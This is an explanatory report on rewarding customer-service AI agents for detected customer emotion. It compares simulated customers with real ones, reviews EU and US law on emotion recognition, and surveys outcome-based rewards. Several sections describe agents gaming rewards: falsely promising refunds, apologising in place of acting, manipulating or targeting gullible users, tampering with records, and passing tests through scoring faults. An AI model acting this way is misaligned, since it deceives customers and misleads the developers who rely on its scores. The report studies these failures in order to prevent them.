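The lie about bookings should carry over most directly to training on detected emotion, because an emotion detector would pick up the couple's delight at their anniversary table just as their rating did.

Meta's problem with premature goodbyes applies only partly to AI trained on customer emotion. Meta's reward model scored the chatbot's own words, so a phrase such as "sending love" could earn a reward whatever the user thought of it. A detector that scores the customer's next message is harder to exploit. A customer who says hello and gets a goodbye will probably write back in confusion, and the emotion score will fall. Ending the conversation early would still earn a reward if the customer left without writing again and only the final score counted.

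An emotion score might sometimes discourage behaviour that approval encourages. A user who is furious with a colleague may give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that agrees with every complaint, while her messages grow angrier. A reward for positive sentiment would penalise that conversation. It would also penalise a justified refusal that upset her, as the heart model sometimes did.

Emotion scores can also distinguish annoyance from indifference, whereas Meta's data recorded both as no heart. But training on these scores exposes the agent to the detector's mistakes, a problem largely avoided when users deliberately tap a heart.

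The size of Meta's effects is a poor guide to what would happen in customer service. Heart reactions rose most where people wanted company or role-play with a character, and a warmer reply may be most of what those people came for. A customer who wants an $80 refund has less use for warmth, and she can eventually check her bank account to see whether the money arrived.

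## Do results from simulated customers hold for real ones?

In most experiments that train agents on emotion scores, a language model simulates the customer and supplies the score. The results hold for real customers only if those customers would react much as the simulated ones do.

### How a simulated customer produces a score

Tencent's RLVER experiment used a simulator called SAGE, which Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Sentient Agent as a Judge* to test how well language models support people emotionally. SAGE gives a language model a persona, the background to the conversation, a goal and a hidden intention. Before the conversation starts, a language model also writes rules for how this character will react to different kinds of reply.

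For the double charge, a designer might invent a 41-year-old bookkeeper who hates being rushed. Her goal is to get her $80 back, and her hidden intention is to hear that the mistake was not hers. Her emotion score starts at 40 out of 100. When the agent apologises, the model infers how the reply would affect her and generates her inner thoughts, perhaps that the agent was kind but has not mentioned the money. It raises the score to 44, then reasons again to write her next message.

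If the reaction rules specify that an apology calms the simulated bookkeeper, training will tend to reward apologies, regardless of how a real bookkeeper would feel.

### Are the scores verifiable?

Wang and colleagues call RLVER's rewards "verifiable" because the simulator derives each score deterministically, through stated steps based on the persona, the conversation and the goal. Developers can repeat the calculation and check whether the simulator's reasons contradict the persona. In mathematics, where the term is common, a program can also check a model's answer against the correct one. Developers can't check an emotion score this way, because no person felt the emotion being scored.

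The researchers also argue that these scores avoid the reward hacking seen with learned reward models, which are opaque. But the simulator is also a learned model. If it scores a soothing phrase too highly, an agent can learn to use that phrase, and the simulator may generate a plausible explanation for the high score each time.

Zhang and colleagues compared SAGE's emotion scores with ratings based on the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, a questionnaire about the quality of a relationship, used particularly in counselling. The ratings came from the language model DeepSeek-V3 rather than from clients. It read the simulated users' inner thoughts and rated them against 12 statements from the questionnaire. These ratings had a correlation of 0.818 with the emotion scores.

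DeepSeek-V3 was also the default simulator, and it had written the inner thoughts to explain the scores. A high correlation would therefore be likely even if the simulated people were unrealistic. The emotion scores also had a correlation of 0.788 with DeepSeek-V3's ratings of how natural, attentive and emotionally connected the conversations were, but this result has a similar weakness.

Better evidence comes from four human annotators who read 100 conversations in progress and judged whether the user's emotion score should rise or fall. Their judgments matched SAGE's 85.3 percent of the time on average, and each other's 78.5 percent of the time. SAGE predicts fairly well what onlookers expect. But the annotators were guessing about someone else's feelings, and they judged only the direction of the change. The size of the change also matters, because the reward differs greatly depending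 on whether an apology raises the score by 4 points or 30, and people who agree on the direction may disagree on the size.

### A more demanding simulator

Wang and colleagues also trained agents with a stricter, more reserved version of the simulated user. It accepted 33.1 percent of the agent's strategies, compared with 52.4 percent for the standard version, and revealed less about its emotions and needs. The researchers tested every agent with both versions:

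| Agent | Simulated user in the test | Trained with standard user | Trained with demanding user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons before replying | Standard | 79.2 | 66.4 |
| Reasons before replying | Demanding | 59.6 | 44.7 |
| Replies directly | Standard | 61.7 | 19.8 |
| Replies directly | Demanding | 47.7 | 25.9 |

The best agent scored about 20 points lower when the only change was a more demanding simulated user in the test. Training with the demanding user also gave worse results in every comparison, even when the test used the same kind of user. Without a reasoning step, the agent trained this way scored only 19.8 on the standard test, not far above the untrained model's 13.3.

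The researchers suggest that a strict simulated customer gives a weak agent too little positive feedback to discover better replies. A company therefore can't make training more reliable just by making its simulated customers harder to please. The comparison also doesn't show which version of the simulated customer is closer to real people.

Some learning carries over between simulators. The training method in *EIBench*, which uses its own simulated users, also raised scores on SAGE, another simulator, by 12.4 points. That makes it less likely that the agent merely learned the quirks of one simulator, but both simulators could misrepresent how people react in the same way.

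### People and simulators with the same service tasks

Several recent studies have had people play the customer instead of a language model. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models that played the same airline and retail customers with the same agent. The 165 tasks came from τ-bench, the predecessor of the τ²-bench test that Meituan's agents were tested on. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison on 18 retail tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria.

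| Share of customer messages | People | Simulated customers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contain polite words | 15.3% | 49.0% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Suggest another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Contain polite words | 19.9% | 39.2% | Seshadri and colleagues |
| Contain a question | 9.8% | 18.8% | Seshadri and colleagues |

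Zhou and colleagues' figures for simulated customers come from tests in which GPT-4o played the customer. In one of their examples, the agent opened the wrong flight reservation. The human customer twice replied "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o apologised and told the agent to add three bags to a booking for a different trip.

The agent completed 63.6 percent of tasks with people and up to 77.8 percent with simulated customers. Most general-purpose models playing the customer made the agent's work easier than people did. These models gave more information at the start and cooperated when the agent made mistakes.

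Seshadri and colleagues found that simulations could either overestimate or underestimate an agent's success with real customers. On tasks that the agent had completed in 60 percent of simulated runs, it succeeded with only 39 percent of US participants. On tasks it had never completed in simulation, it succeeded with 30.8 percent of them. Chance may explain part of the second result, because the researchers had grouped the tasks using only five simulated runs of each. Changing the model that played the customer, while keeping the same agent, could also move the success rate from 67.0 to 75.9 percent.

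Simulated customers represent some groups less accurately than others. The agent succeeded in 50.6 percent of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 percent with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated results were also less accurate for the second group, so an agent tuned in simulation could serve these customers poorly without its developers noticing.

Language models also rate service differently from people. When GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations as the human participants in Zhou and colleagues' study, its overall score was higher than theirs by 18 percent of the scale. It gave the agent much higher scores for seeming human-like, but slightly lower scores for completing the task.

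Telling simulated customers to behave more like people helped only partly. On 50 tasks, a prompt that asked GPT-5-mini to vary its tone, push back and show frustration cut the share of polite messages from 44 to 28 percent, closer to the 11 percent for people. But the model also used emotional language less often, and its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point index.

Everyone in these two studies was playing an assigned role. Someone who has really lost $80 may be less patient than a participant pretending to have lost it.

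### Walking away and pushing back

Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, studied 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, who had their own money at stake. Of these conversations, 793 ended in a verified payment. Chen gave a simulator the real conversation up to a certain point, had it write the customer's next message, and compared that message with the real one.

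The simulator closely matched customers who eventually bought, but it made those who never bought seem far too interested. These non-buyers showed resistance in 25.1 percent of their real messages but only 13.5 percent of the simulated ones. They weighed up the purchase in 21.9 percent of real messages and 40.1 percent of simulated ones. Adding an instruction that the customer could lose interest made the simulated customers less interested overall, but the simulator's errors on buyers and non-buyers still differed by almost as much.

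These were sales conversations, and a customer who is owed a refund has more reason to stay than a sales prospect does. Still, some customers who were charged twice give up. A simulated customer who keeps answering politely gives the agent chances to recover that those customers would not.

Simulators do not always give in too easily, though. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compared simulators with people in WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. Real users pushed back in 20.5 percent of replies after the assistant had challenged their position, and in 8.2 percent after it had endorsed it. The main simulator, a GPT-6 model, pushed back in 27.1 percent of replies in both cases.

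Whether the assistant was right had a much larger effect on this simulator. When the assistant endorsed a position that another language model judged incorrect, the simulator disputed it 58.1 percent of the time, compared with 12.2 percent for real users. It sometimes corrected a claim its own character had made. Two Claude simulators changed their behaviour after a challenge about as much as people did, but they pushed back far more often overall.

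Studies of emotional support also report some simulated people who are too agreeable and others who are too resistant. *Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models* (2026) criticises existing simulators for portraying mostly cooperative people who seldom resist advice. Experts in *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (2025) likewise found a simulated client too agreeable. But in *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025), a trainee complained that a simulated patient kept refusing suggestions, whereas most real people would lie and call the suggestion a good idea. One of the main problems with detecting real customers' emotions is that people are polite when they are unhappy, and a simulator that always voiced its doubts would hide that problem.

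### Do simulators reward sympathy too readily?

The service studies show that simulated customers are usually more polite and cooperative than real ones, and that language models rate the experience more generously than people do. None of these studies measured whether simulated customers also reward sympathy too much. Testing this would require comparing how much the same sympathetic reply raises the emotion scores of simulated and real customers.

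As with an emotion detector, a simulator that scores every reply too high by the same amount does little harm in training, but one that overrates apologies in particular can teach the agent to apologise instead of giving a refund. A company can't tell which kind it has from how polite the simulator is in general. It needs to check both the simulator's average behaviour and what the simulator reacts to, because Huang's results show that a simulator can push back about as often as people do on average and still react to the wrong things.

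Default simulators probably overrate sympathy, because they are cooperative and judge the experience more favorably than the outcome. This is less certain for simulators with strict instructions. Meituan's simulated customers mostly rejected vouchers, and SAGE's simulated users usually ended near the bottom of the scale with the untrained model.

### Do they notice false assurances?

The case that simulators miss false assurances is stronger, because it depends on what information is available to them. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) had three people read 150 conversations between service agents and simulated customers and rate how satisfying they were, without knowing whether the agent had completed the task. The agent had failed in 57.5 percent of the conversations rated as satisfying and 57.3 percent of the whole sample, so the ratings carried essentially no information about success.

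A language model that rated only how the conversation felt was no better at telling success from failure. A model also given the customer's goal and the agent's actions in company systems did much better. In a larger set of conversations, 40.2 percent failed overall, but only 20 percent of those this model approved had failed.

People and models were both misled when they could not see the outcome. A real customer cannot see it during the chat either, but she can check her account the next week. A simulation usually ends with the chat, so the simulated customer has no chance to check. A standard simulator will therefore miss false assurances that real customers would later discover, although no study here has compared the two directly. Designers can fix this by showing the simulated customer the outcome before it gives its score, as the shopping experiment with delayed ratings did.

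A simulator's general knowledge offers only limited protection against false claims by the agent. A simulator like Huang's might reject the claim that banks always take 90 days to return money, where a real customer would accept it. But it has no way to check the agent's claim to have sent the refund.

Tests of realism may not expose the problem either. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave simulated users ten faults, such as an instruction to approve broken work. Existing evaluation methods detected at most six of them, and some overall scores favoured the users who approved broken work. The tasks involved making things such as apps and documents, which real users inspected before accepting.

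### A study with real customers

LUSTER's test used paid participants and left out the agent trained on sentiment alone, so it could not settle whether results from simulated customers hold for real ones. A better study would randomly assign customers who contact a company with real problems to one of four agents, all built from the same model. One agent would have no further training, and the others would be trained on emotion scores, problem resolution, or both.

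The company would record the emotion score during the chat and ask customers at the end how they felt. A month later, it would check its payment records and ask them again. If the agent trained on emotion had happier customers at the end of the chat but turned out a month later to have solved fewer of their problems, the harm that theory predicts would have occurred with real customers.

Each customer would also be paired with a simulated one who has the same problem and opening message. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a model for this design, had 530 people compare four chatbots without knowing which was which, then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each person. The simulation reproduced the overall ranking of the chatbots but was poor at predicting individual judgements. That weakness matters for training methods that compare several replies to the same customer, because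 they need the simulator to predict how that customer would judge each reply.

The company could test the effect of sympathy directly by randomly adding a sympathetic sentence to some replies and leaving the rest unchanged. If the added sentence raised the twins' scores more than real customers' self-reports, that would show that the simulator overrates sympathy.

The study would need about 1,200 customers per agent to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in resolution from 54.7 to 49.0 percent, the size of LUSTER's loss with Llama, at the usual 5 percent significance level. LUSTER's test had about 100 per agent.

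The company could not ethically let an agent lie to customers about their money. It could check each of the agent's claims about refunds against its records and block the false ones before customers saw them. The researchers would then not see how customers react to those messages, but they could still count how often each agent tried to send one.

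## What does the law allow?

The European Union has the most detailed rules on emotion detection. How they apply depends on whether the software analyses a voice, a face or typed words, and on whether the person is a customer or an employee. The main law, the AI Act, was adopted in 2024 and defines an emotion recognition system as AI meant to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data, which is data derived from their bodies or behaviour by technical processing. *Recital 18 Emotion recognition system*, a page on ai-act-law.eu that reproduces the Act's explanatory text, lists satisfaction as an emotion, so a company can't avoid the rules by renaming its anger score a satisfaction score.

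### Voices and typed words

Voices, facial expressions and typing rhythm can supply biometric data, but typed words do not. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, first published in February 2025, gives sentiment analysis of written text as an example that falls outside the definition. If the customer with the double charge phones the shop and software infers anger from her tone, the emotion rules apply. When she types the same complaint into a chat instead, they apply only if the software analyses how she types as well as her words.

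A transcript of a phone call is harder to classify. If the detector reads only the transcript, the company could argue that it is analysing words, even though other software had to process the customer's voice to produce the transcript. That argument would fail if the detector also used pitch or volume.

Software is recognising emotion if it is used to infer anger from a raised voice, but not if it only detects the raised voice. A reward that subtracts a point whenever a customer shouts would probably count as emotion recognition, because its purpose is to teach the agent not to make customers angry.

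In its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), the European Commission interprets "biometric data" broadly, to include data that cannot identify anyone. The Act's text is less clear. The Commission's *Recital 14* page shows that lawmakers wanted the term interpreted in light of EU data protection law, which requires biometric data to allow or confirm a person's identification. A court could adopt this narrower reading because the guidelines do not bind it.

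The legal definition of emotion recognition concerns natural persons, so it appears to exclude customers simulated by a language model. Most published experiments with emotion rewards used simulated customers, and so would not have counted as emotion recognition under it.

### Customers and staff

The EU AI Act bans AI that infers people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Lawmakers were concerned about the unequal power of employers and workers and doubted the science behind emotion inference, according to *Recital 44* (artificialintelligenceact.eu). A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

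The European Commission uses call centres to illustrate the workplace ban on emotion recognition. A centre may not use webcams and voice recognition to track its employees' anger. The ban does not stop it from tracking anger or impatience in customers' voices, for instance to help employees cope with angry callers. A centre may also use emotion recognition to train staff, provided that the results are not shared with the personnel department and do not affect assessment, promotion or the working relationship.

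A recorded call usually contains both voices. If the recording keeps the customer and the employee on separate channels, the company can analyse only the customer's voice. Otherwise, software has to separate the speakers, and it makes mistakes. If an employee speaks for five minutes and the software attributes 4 percent of that speech to the customer, the detector analyses 12 seconds of the employee's voice, or 200 minutes over 1,000 such calls.

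The Commission accepts some accidental capture of employees' emotions in comparable situations. A system that detects aggression in a football crowd will also pick up the security staff, and software that analyses emergency calls may pick up the people answering them. These systems stay outside the ban if they are not aimed at employees, but the operator must take precautions and make sure that staff do not suffer as a result. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* likewise calls for safeguards against detecting workers' emotions. A call centre would have a good case for being outside the ban if it discarded the employee's channel, but not if it scored the whole recording and stored the result in the employee's file.

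An AI service agent has no emotions to protect, so a company that trains it only on the agent's own calls largely avoids this problem. The problem still arises when the company trains it on old recordings of human agents, or when an employee takes over a call.

The ban also does not clearly cover a company that judges employees by their customers' emotions, because the software infers the customer's feelings, not the employee's. But the Act separately treats AI that evaluates workers' performance as high-risk.

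### Disclosure now, other duties later

Since 2 August 2026, a company that uses emotion recognition on customers has had to tell them. The date is confirmed on the European Commission's page for its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). McCann FitzGerald's *AI Transparency* explains that the duty falls on the business that uses the system, even if it bought the software from someone else. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* adds that the business must inform people no later than their first contact with the system. On a phone line, that means before the analysis begins. An announcement that a company may record calls "for training purposes" would probably not be enough, since it does not mention emotions. A separate rule requires the makers of AI agents to ensure that people know they are dealing with AI.

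Emotion recognition outside workplaces and schools is also high-risk under the Act, which brings duties such as risk management, technical documentation, record-keeping, human oversight and adequate accuracy. The European Commission's draft guidelines give another call centre example, a system that uses the tone, pitch and volume of customers' voices to compile satisfaction statistics, decide when to pass a caller to a human agent, or improve the customer care unit. The example doesn't mention training an AI agent, but the detector would infer the same emotions from the same voices.

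The Act exempts some uses from its high-risk rules, for example when the AI only does preparatory work for a human assessment. The exemption never applies to systems that profile people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate their characteristics or behaviour. An emotion detector that scores identifiable customers probably profiles them.

These high-risk duties were due to start on the same day as the duty to inform, but an EU law called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The law took effect on 27 July 2026, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports, less than a week before the original deadline. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, explains that the law also delayed one transparency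 duty, the labelling of AI-generated content by systems already on the market, but not the others.

The Commission may still change its reading of the high-risk category. It promised to adopt final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026).

Many companies could be affected. According to *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2509260058*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, more than 10 percent of German call centres analyse customers' emotions by voice in real time.

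### When an agent learns to deceive

The Act also bans harmful manipulation, whether or not the AI detects emotion. The ban applies to AI that uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, substantially impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

An AI system can learn to deceive or manipulate people without anyone intending it. The European Commission notes in its guidelines that a system may learn deceptive techniques through reinforcement learning because they improve its performance, or manipulative ones because they exploit human feedback. For the second point, it cites work by Skalse and colleagues on reward hacking. The Commission makes allowance for incidental manipulation and for a language model's occasional false statements, especially if the provider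 has taken suitable precautions. That defence would be weak for a company that kept rewarding an agent for customers' moods after its own records had shown false promises of refunds.

The requirement of significant harm still excludes many cases. If the shop's agent falsely tells the customer that her refund is on its way, it may stop her from disputing the charge with her bank, but losing $80 would rarely count as significant harm. A bank's agent that falsely assured customers it had blocked their stolen cards could do far more damage.

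The false refund promise is easier to challenge under EU consumer law. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive requires authorities to show only that a misleading practice is likely to affect an average consumer's decision about a transaction. They don't have to prove significant harm.

A related ban protects people whose age, disability or social or economic situation makes them vulnerable. It could apply if a customer service AI learned to single out customers who are easily misled, as the therapy chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues did with its users. The ban does not cover gullibility alone, but an AI might identify gullible customers by signs of old age.

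Telling customers about emotion detection helps a company's legal position. The Commission considers it lawful persuasion to analyse customers' emotions, with their knowledge, to improve service. It contrasts this with a seller that secretly infers emotions to offer higher prices when the customer is most likely to buy.

### The fine for Budapest Bank

The best-documented European case about emotions in customer calls predates the AI Act. In February 2022, Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints (about €650,000) under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The authority's summary appears in the European Data Protection Board's *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

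The bank recorded every customer service call. Each night, software searched the new recordings for keywords and estimated the customers' emotional state. It ranked customers by how likely they were to be dissatisfied or angry, and employees chose whom to call back to find out why. The bank kept the results with the recordings for 45 days. It also used them to rate its staff's work, according to CMS's *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine*.

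The authority objected to how the bank analysed calls with AI, but it did not rule that such analysis is always unlawful. The bank did not tell customers about the emotion analysis or give them a technical way to object to it, and it knew this when it planned the system. Its own impact assessment had found a high risk to customers' rights, but it had not put its safeguards into practice.

The authority found breaches of the rules on lawful processing, purpose limitation, transparency, the right to object and privacy by design. According to Lewis Silkin's *Budapest Bank stung with fine for carrying out emotional AI analysis incorrectly* (2022), it also treated the aim of retaining customers by keeping them satisfied as marketing. This matters because people have an unconditional right to object to direct marketing, whereas a company can sometimes override other objections.

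The bank had to stop analysing emotions unless it could comply with the GDPR. DLA Piper reports that the authority thought only freely given and informed consent could justify analysing emotions in voices. Other national authorities might accept a different justification, but a company that relied on the bank's reasoning would take a considerable risk. The fine was still the largest in Hungary under the GDPR when CMS reviewed the authority's annual report for 2025.

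### Reusing recordings for training

The bank used its scores to choose whom to call. Training an agent on them is another purpose, and the GDPR requires a company to justify each purpose. The GDPR covers typed chats as well as voices, so it still applies to a text detector that falls outside the AI Act's emotion rules.

Suppose the shop recorded the double-charge call to handle the complaint. Before reusing the recording for training, it must either get consent or assess whether the new purpose is compatible with the old one. The GDPR requires it to consider how closely the purposes are linked, what the customer could expect when she called, how sensitive the data are, how the new use might affect her, and what safeguards apply. Checking a transcript to correct a faulty refund procedure is close to the original purpose, while scoring her anger to teach an agent which phrases calm people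 is further from it.

The shop also needs a legal basis for the training. Companies often rely on their legitimate interests, which requires them to show that the processing is necessary and that the customer's interests do not outweigh their own. If the agent could learn just as well from refund records, the shop would struggle to show that it needed emotion scores.

The company must tell customers about the new purpose before training starts. It should use no more data than the training requires, for instance by removing names and account numbers, and delete the recordings once it no longer needs them. Employees on the recordings also have data protection rights.

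Objections are easiest to respect before training. The shop can leave a customer's calls out of the next training run, but it can't easily remove their influence from an agent that has already learned from them. Deleting the recordings may not be enough, because a model can sometimes reproduce personal data from its training. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, advised regulators to decide case by case whether a trained model is anonymous.

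Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also stresses that a practice the AI Act does not ban may still be unlawful under the GDPR.

### The United States

American companies face a greater risk from private lawsuits than from rules written for emotion detection. California's wiretapping law requires the consent of everyone on a confidential call, and people can claim $5,000 per violation. In *Ambriz v. Google*, customers who had phoned companies including Verizon and Hulu sued Google, accusing it of listening in through its contact centre software. A federal judge let the case proceed in February 2025, reasoning that Google could count as an outside eavesdropper if it was capable of using the calls for its own purposes, such as training AI models, even if it had not done so. Other judges have required evidence of actual use. A company that buys call analysis therefore has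 good reason to forbid the vendor by contract from training on its calls.

Illinois requires a company to get written consent before it collects a voiceprint, and sets damages at $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. In 2022, a federal judge allowed a suit under this law to proceed over an AI voice assistant that took drive-through orders at McDonald's. A detector that measures only emotion may fall outside the law if it cannot identify the speaker.

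Recent state rules mostly concern disclosure. A 2025 Maine law requires businesses to tell consumers they are dealing with a chatbot if they might otherwise mistake it for a person. Utah requires disclosure when a customer clearly asks whether they are dealing with AI. In Congress, the proposed Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025 would require companies to disclose AI in customer service calls and transfer callers to a person on request. At the end of 2025, no federal statute dealt specifically with detecting customers' emotions.

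### How the rules apply to each kind of training

In the EU, the same reward formula can be illegal or almost unregulated, depending on where the emotion score comes from:

| Source of the emotion score | Main EU rules as of December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Employees' voices or faces | Banned, with narrow medical and safety exceptions |
| Customers' voices or faces | Disclosure and the GDPR, with high-risk duties from December 2027 |
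| Customers' typed words | The GDPR, but no special duties for emotion recognition |
| Simulated customers | No special duties for emotion recognition |

The AI Act's emotion rules currently require only disclosure when companies detect emotion in customers' voices, but the Hungarian decision suggests the GDPR may also require consent. The GDPR can apply to simulated customers too, if a company builds them from real customers' conversations.

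Where the emotion score came from matters less once the agent is deployed. Even an agent trained entirely on simulated customers must not mislead real ones, and the bans on harmful manipulation and unfair commercial practices apply to it in full.

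## What could an agent be rewarded for instead?

A company that wants its agent to solve problems can reward it based on whether the problems are solved. Company records show some outcomes directly. For the rest, companies rely on indirect signs, such as whether the customer comes back.

### Checking the records

A record check compares the company's records after a contact with the state they should be in. The simplest version gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The result can arrive within seconds when the agent's own action completes the request, as with a change of address. With a refund, the company can check only that a claim exists when the chat ends, and it may have to wait ten days to see whether the money went out.

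A false reassurance fails this check because there is no claim in the records. An unjustified voucher fails too, if the company counts it as an error in the records. But an agent that can write to the records can game them, for instance by opening claims nobody needs or marking an unsettled claim as settled. The safest record to check is one the agent cannot change, such as the bank's confirmation of the refund.

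Someone also has to know the correct state. In live service, finding it often takes an investigation, but test designers can decide it in advance.

### How τ-bench works

*τ-bench* (2024) tests service agents by checking records. Yao, Shinn and colleagues, who built it, work at Sierra, a company that sells such agents. In each task, a simulated customer follows instructions hidden from the agent, and the agent has a policy document and tools for changing a database of orders or flights.

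In one retail task, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she prefers whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The shop's policy allows only one return or exchange per order, so the correct outcome is to return the bottle. The score is the product of two checks, each worth 0 or 1:

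reward = database is correct × required information given

To pass, the agent must return the bottle, change nothing else in the database, and include the amounts 54.04 and 41.64 in its messages. It can ask its questions in any order and word them as it likes. Mei's instructions also describe her as sad and in debt, but the agent gets no reward for comforting her.

Yao and colleagues note that an agent can pass without doing everything right. For example, it might return the bottle without first asking Mei to confirm, as the policy requires. The gap between passing and acting correctly is wider in tasks where the correct answer is no. If the policy forbids a refund, the database should stay unchanged. An agent that promises the refund but does nothing also leaves the database unchanged, so it can pass unless the second check happens to expose the lie.

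The test also measures consistency, by running each task several times. If an agent succeeds in c of n trials, the chance that k trials picked from those n were all successes is:

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n, and the final score averages the result over all tasks. An agent that succeeds in 6 of 8 trials has a pass^1 of 75 percent. Its pass^2 is 15 ÷ 28, or 54 percent, and its pass^4 is 15 ÷ 70, or 21 percent.

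In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved about 61 percent of the retail tasks in a single trial, but its pass^8, the chance of solving the same task in all eight trials, was only about 25 percent. If every task had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been about 2 percent, so the model must have handled some tasks far more reliably than others. A shop that receives the same complaint thousands of times needs to know which tasks the model handles reliably.

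### Customers who have to act

The simulated customers in τ-bench can only talk. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added telecoms tasks in which the customer must also act, for example by turning off airplane mode on a simulated phone. A program assembles each task from functions that create a fault, actions that repair it, and conditions that must hold at the end, such as a working connection. It confirms that the conditions are not met until every repair is complete. The program can generate 2,285 telecoms tasks. The test uses 114 of them, along with 115 retail and 50 airline tasks.

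An agent cannot pass a telecoms task by persuading the customer that her phone works, because the test checks the phone. Giving the simulated customer a phone to operate also made the simulation more reliable. The simulated customer's error rate was 16 percent in telecoms (6 percent critical), compared with 40 percent in retail (12 percent critical). Agents scored about 20 percentage points lower when they had to guide a customer through the repairs than when they controlled the phone themselves.

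### Recent scores and known faults

When τ²-bench came out, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 49 percent of the telecoms tasks. The best models now solve nearly all of them. The newest scores come from Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026), in *J-tau*, a Japanese version of the test with local names, addresses and prices. They repaired faulty tasks in that version and also tested some models on the original English tasks.

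| Model | Version of the test | Airline | Retail | Telecoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Japanese | 90.7% | 84.5% | 99.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Japanese | 84.7% | 83.0% | 90.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | English, corrected scoring | 87.3% | 81.3% | 85.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | English, corrected scoring | 86.7% | 88.9% | 98.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | English, original scoring | 93.3% | 85.3% | 98.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | English, corrected scoring | 28.7% | 50.9% | 52.0% |

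The last two rows show a fault in the original scoring. When a model gave an empty response or a garbled command, the test treated it as a technical breakdown, retried up to three times, and then left the trial out of the average. Qwen3.5-4B, a very small model, ended 75 of its 150 airline trials with empty responses and still scored 93.3 percent. Counting those trials as failures cut its score by 64.6 points. A training program that discarded broken conversations would make the same mistake, and the agent would not be penalized for breaking off a difficult one.

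Yano and colleagues also found that about 10 percent of the airline and retail tasks were invalid. In some, the customer had several payment cards and no instruction about which to use, so the agent passed only if it happened to pick the expected one. After the repairs, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 77.8 percent on six such airline tasks, compared with 27.8 percent on the English originals.

In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), experts rechecked 112 τ²-bench verdicts and disagreed with 11. Eight of those verdicts were failures that should have been passes. The paper calls these retail tasks, although its main example concerns flights. In that example, a customer cancelled two reservations and asked what her other upcoming flights cost. The agent correctly answered $708, but the test's expected answer was $1,628, which included the flights she was cancelling.

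The other three were passes that should have been failures. In one, a customer asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred her to a human agent without doing anything else. The expected result was an unchanged database, so the agent passed. Three wrong passes in 112 barely affect the average score on a test, but they would be more harmful as rewards, because training would reinforce whatever the agent did to get them.

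### No repeat contact

When a company has no record of the outcome, it can use repeat contacts, as the Alibaba researchers did. The reward is 1 if the customer does not come back about the same issue, on any channel, within a set period such as seven days. This measure covers almost every kind of problem and needs no survey.

Rewarding an agent when customers don't come back depends on the company's ability to recognise a returning customer. evidueMaker (2026), in *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*, asked users of Intercom's service agent, Fin, whether they had compared its results with their email and phone records. One reply describes how to do this by matching contacts by customer, flagging any new contact within 72 hours and again within seven days, and reading a sample to separate old problems from new ones.

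An agent could game the measure by promising a result that will arrive only after the period ends, or by making it seem pointless to come back. Customers who give up count as successes, just like those whose problem was resolved.

### When silence counts as success

Some companies that sell service agents charge by the resolution, so their income depends on how they define a resolved contact. Intercom's *Fin pricing* lists a fee of $0.99 per resolution and defines two kinds. In a confirmed resolution, the customer responds to Fin's answer with something like "Ok thanks". In an assumed resolution, the customer leaves without asking for more help and stays silent for 24 hours, so Intercom also charges when a customer does this out of frustration.

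The rules have some safeguards. Intercom cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, even in another billing period. It also does not charge when a customer asks for a person, or when Fin detects frustration and transfers her to one. But if she phones or starts a new chat, the charge for the first conversation stands unless someone connects the two.

According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, Intercom's longer guide to the fees, a company can have Fin collect information from customers who ask for a person. If one of these customers goes silent after Fin asks for more details, the conversation still counts as resolved and Intercom charges for it.

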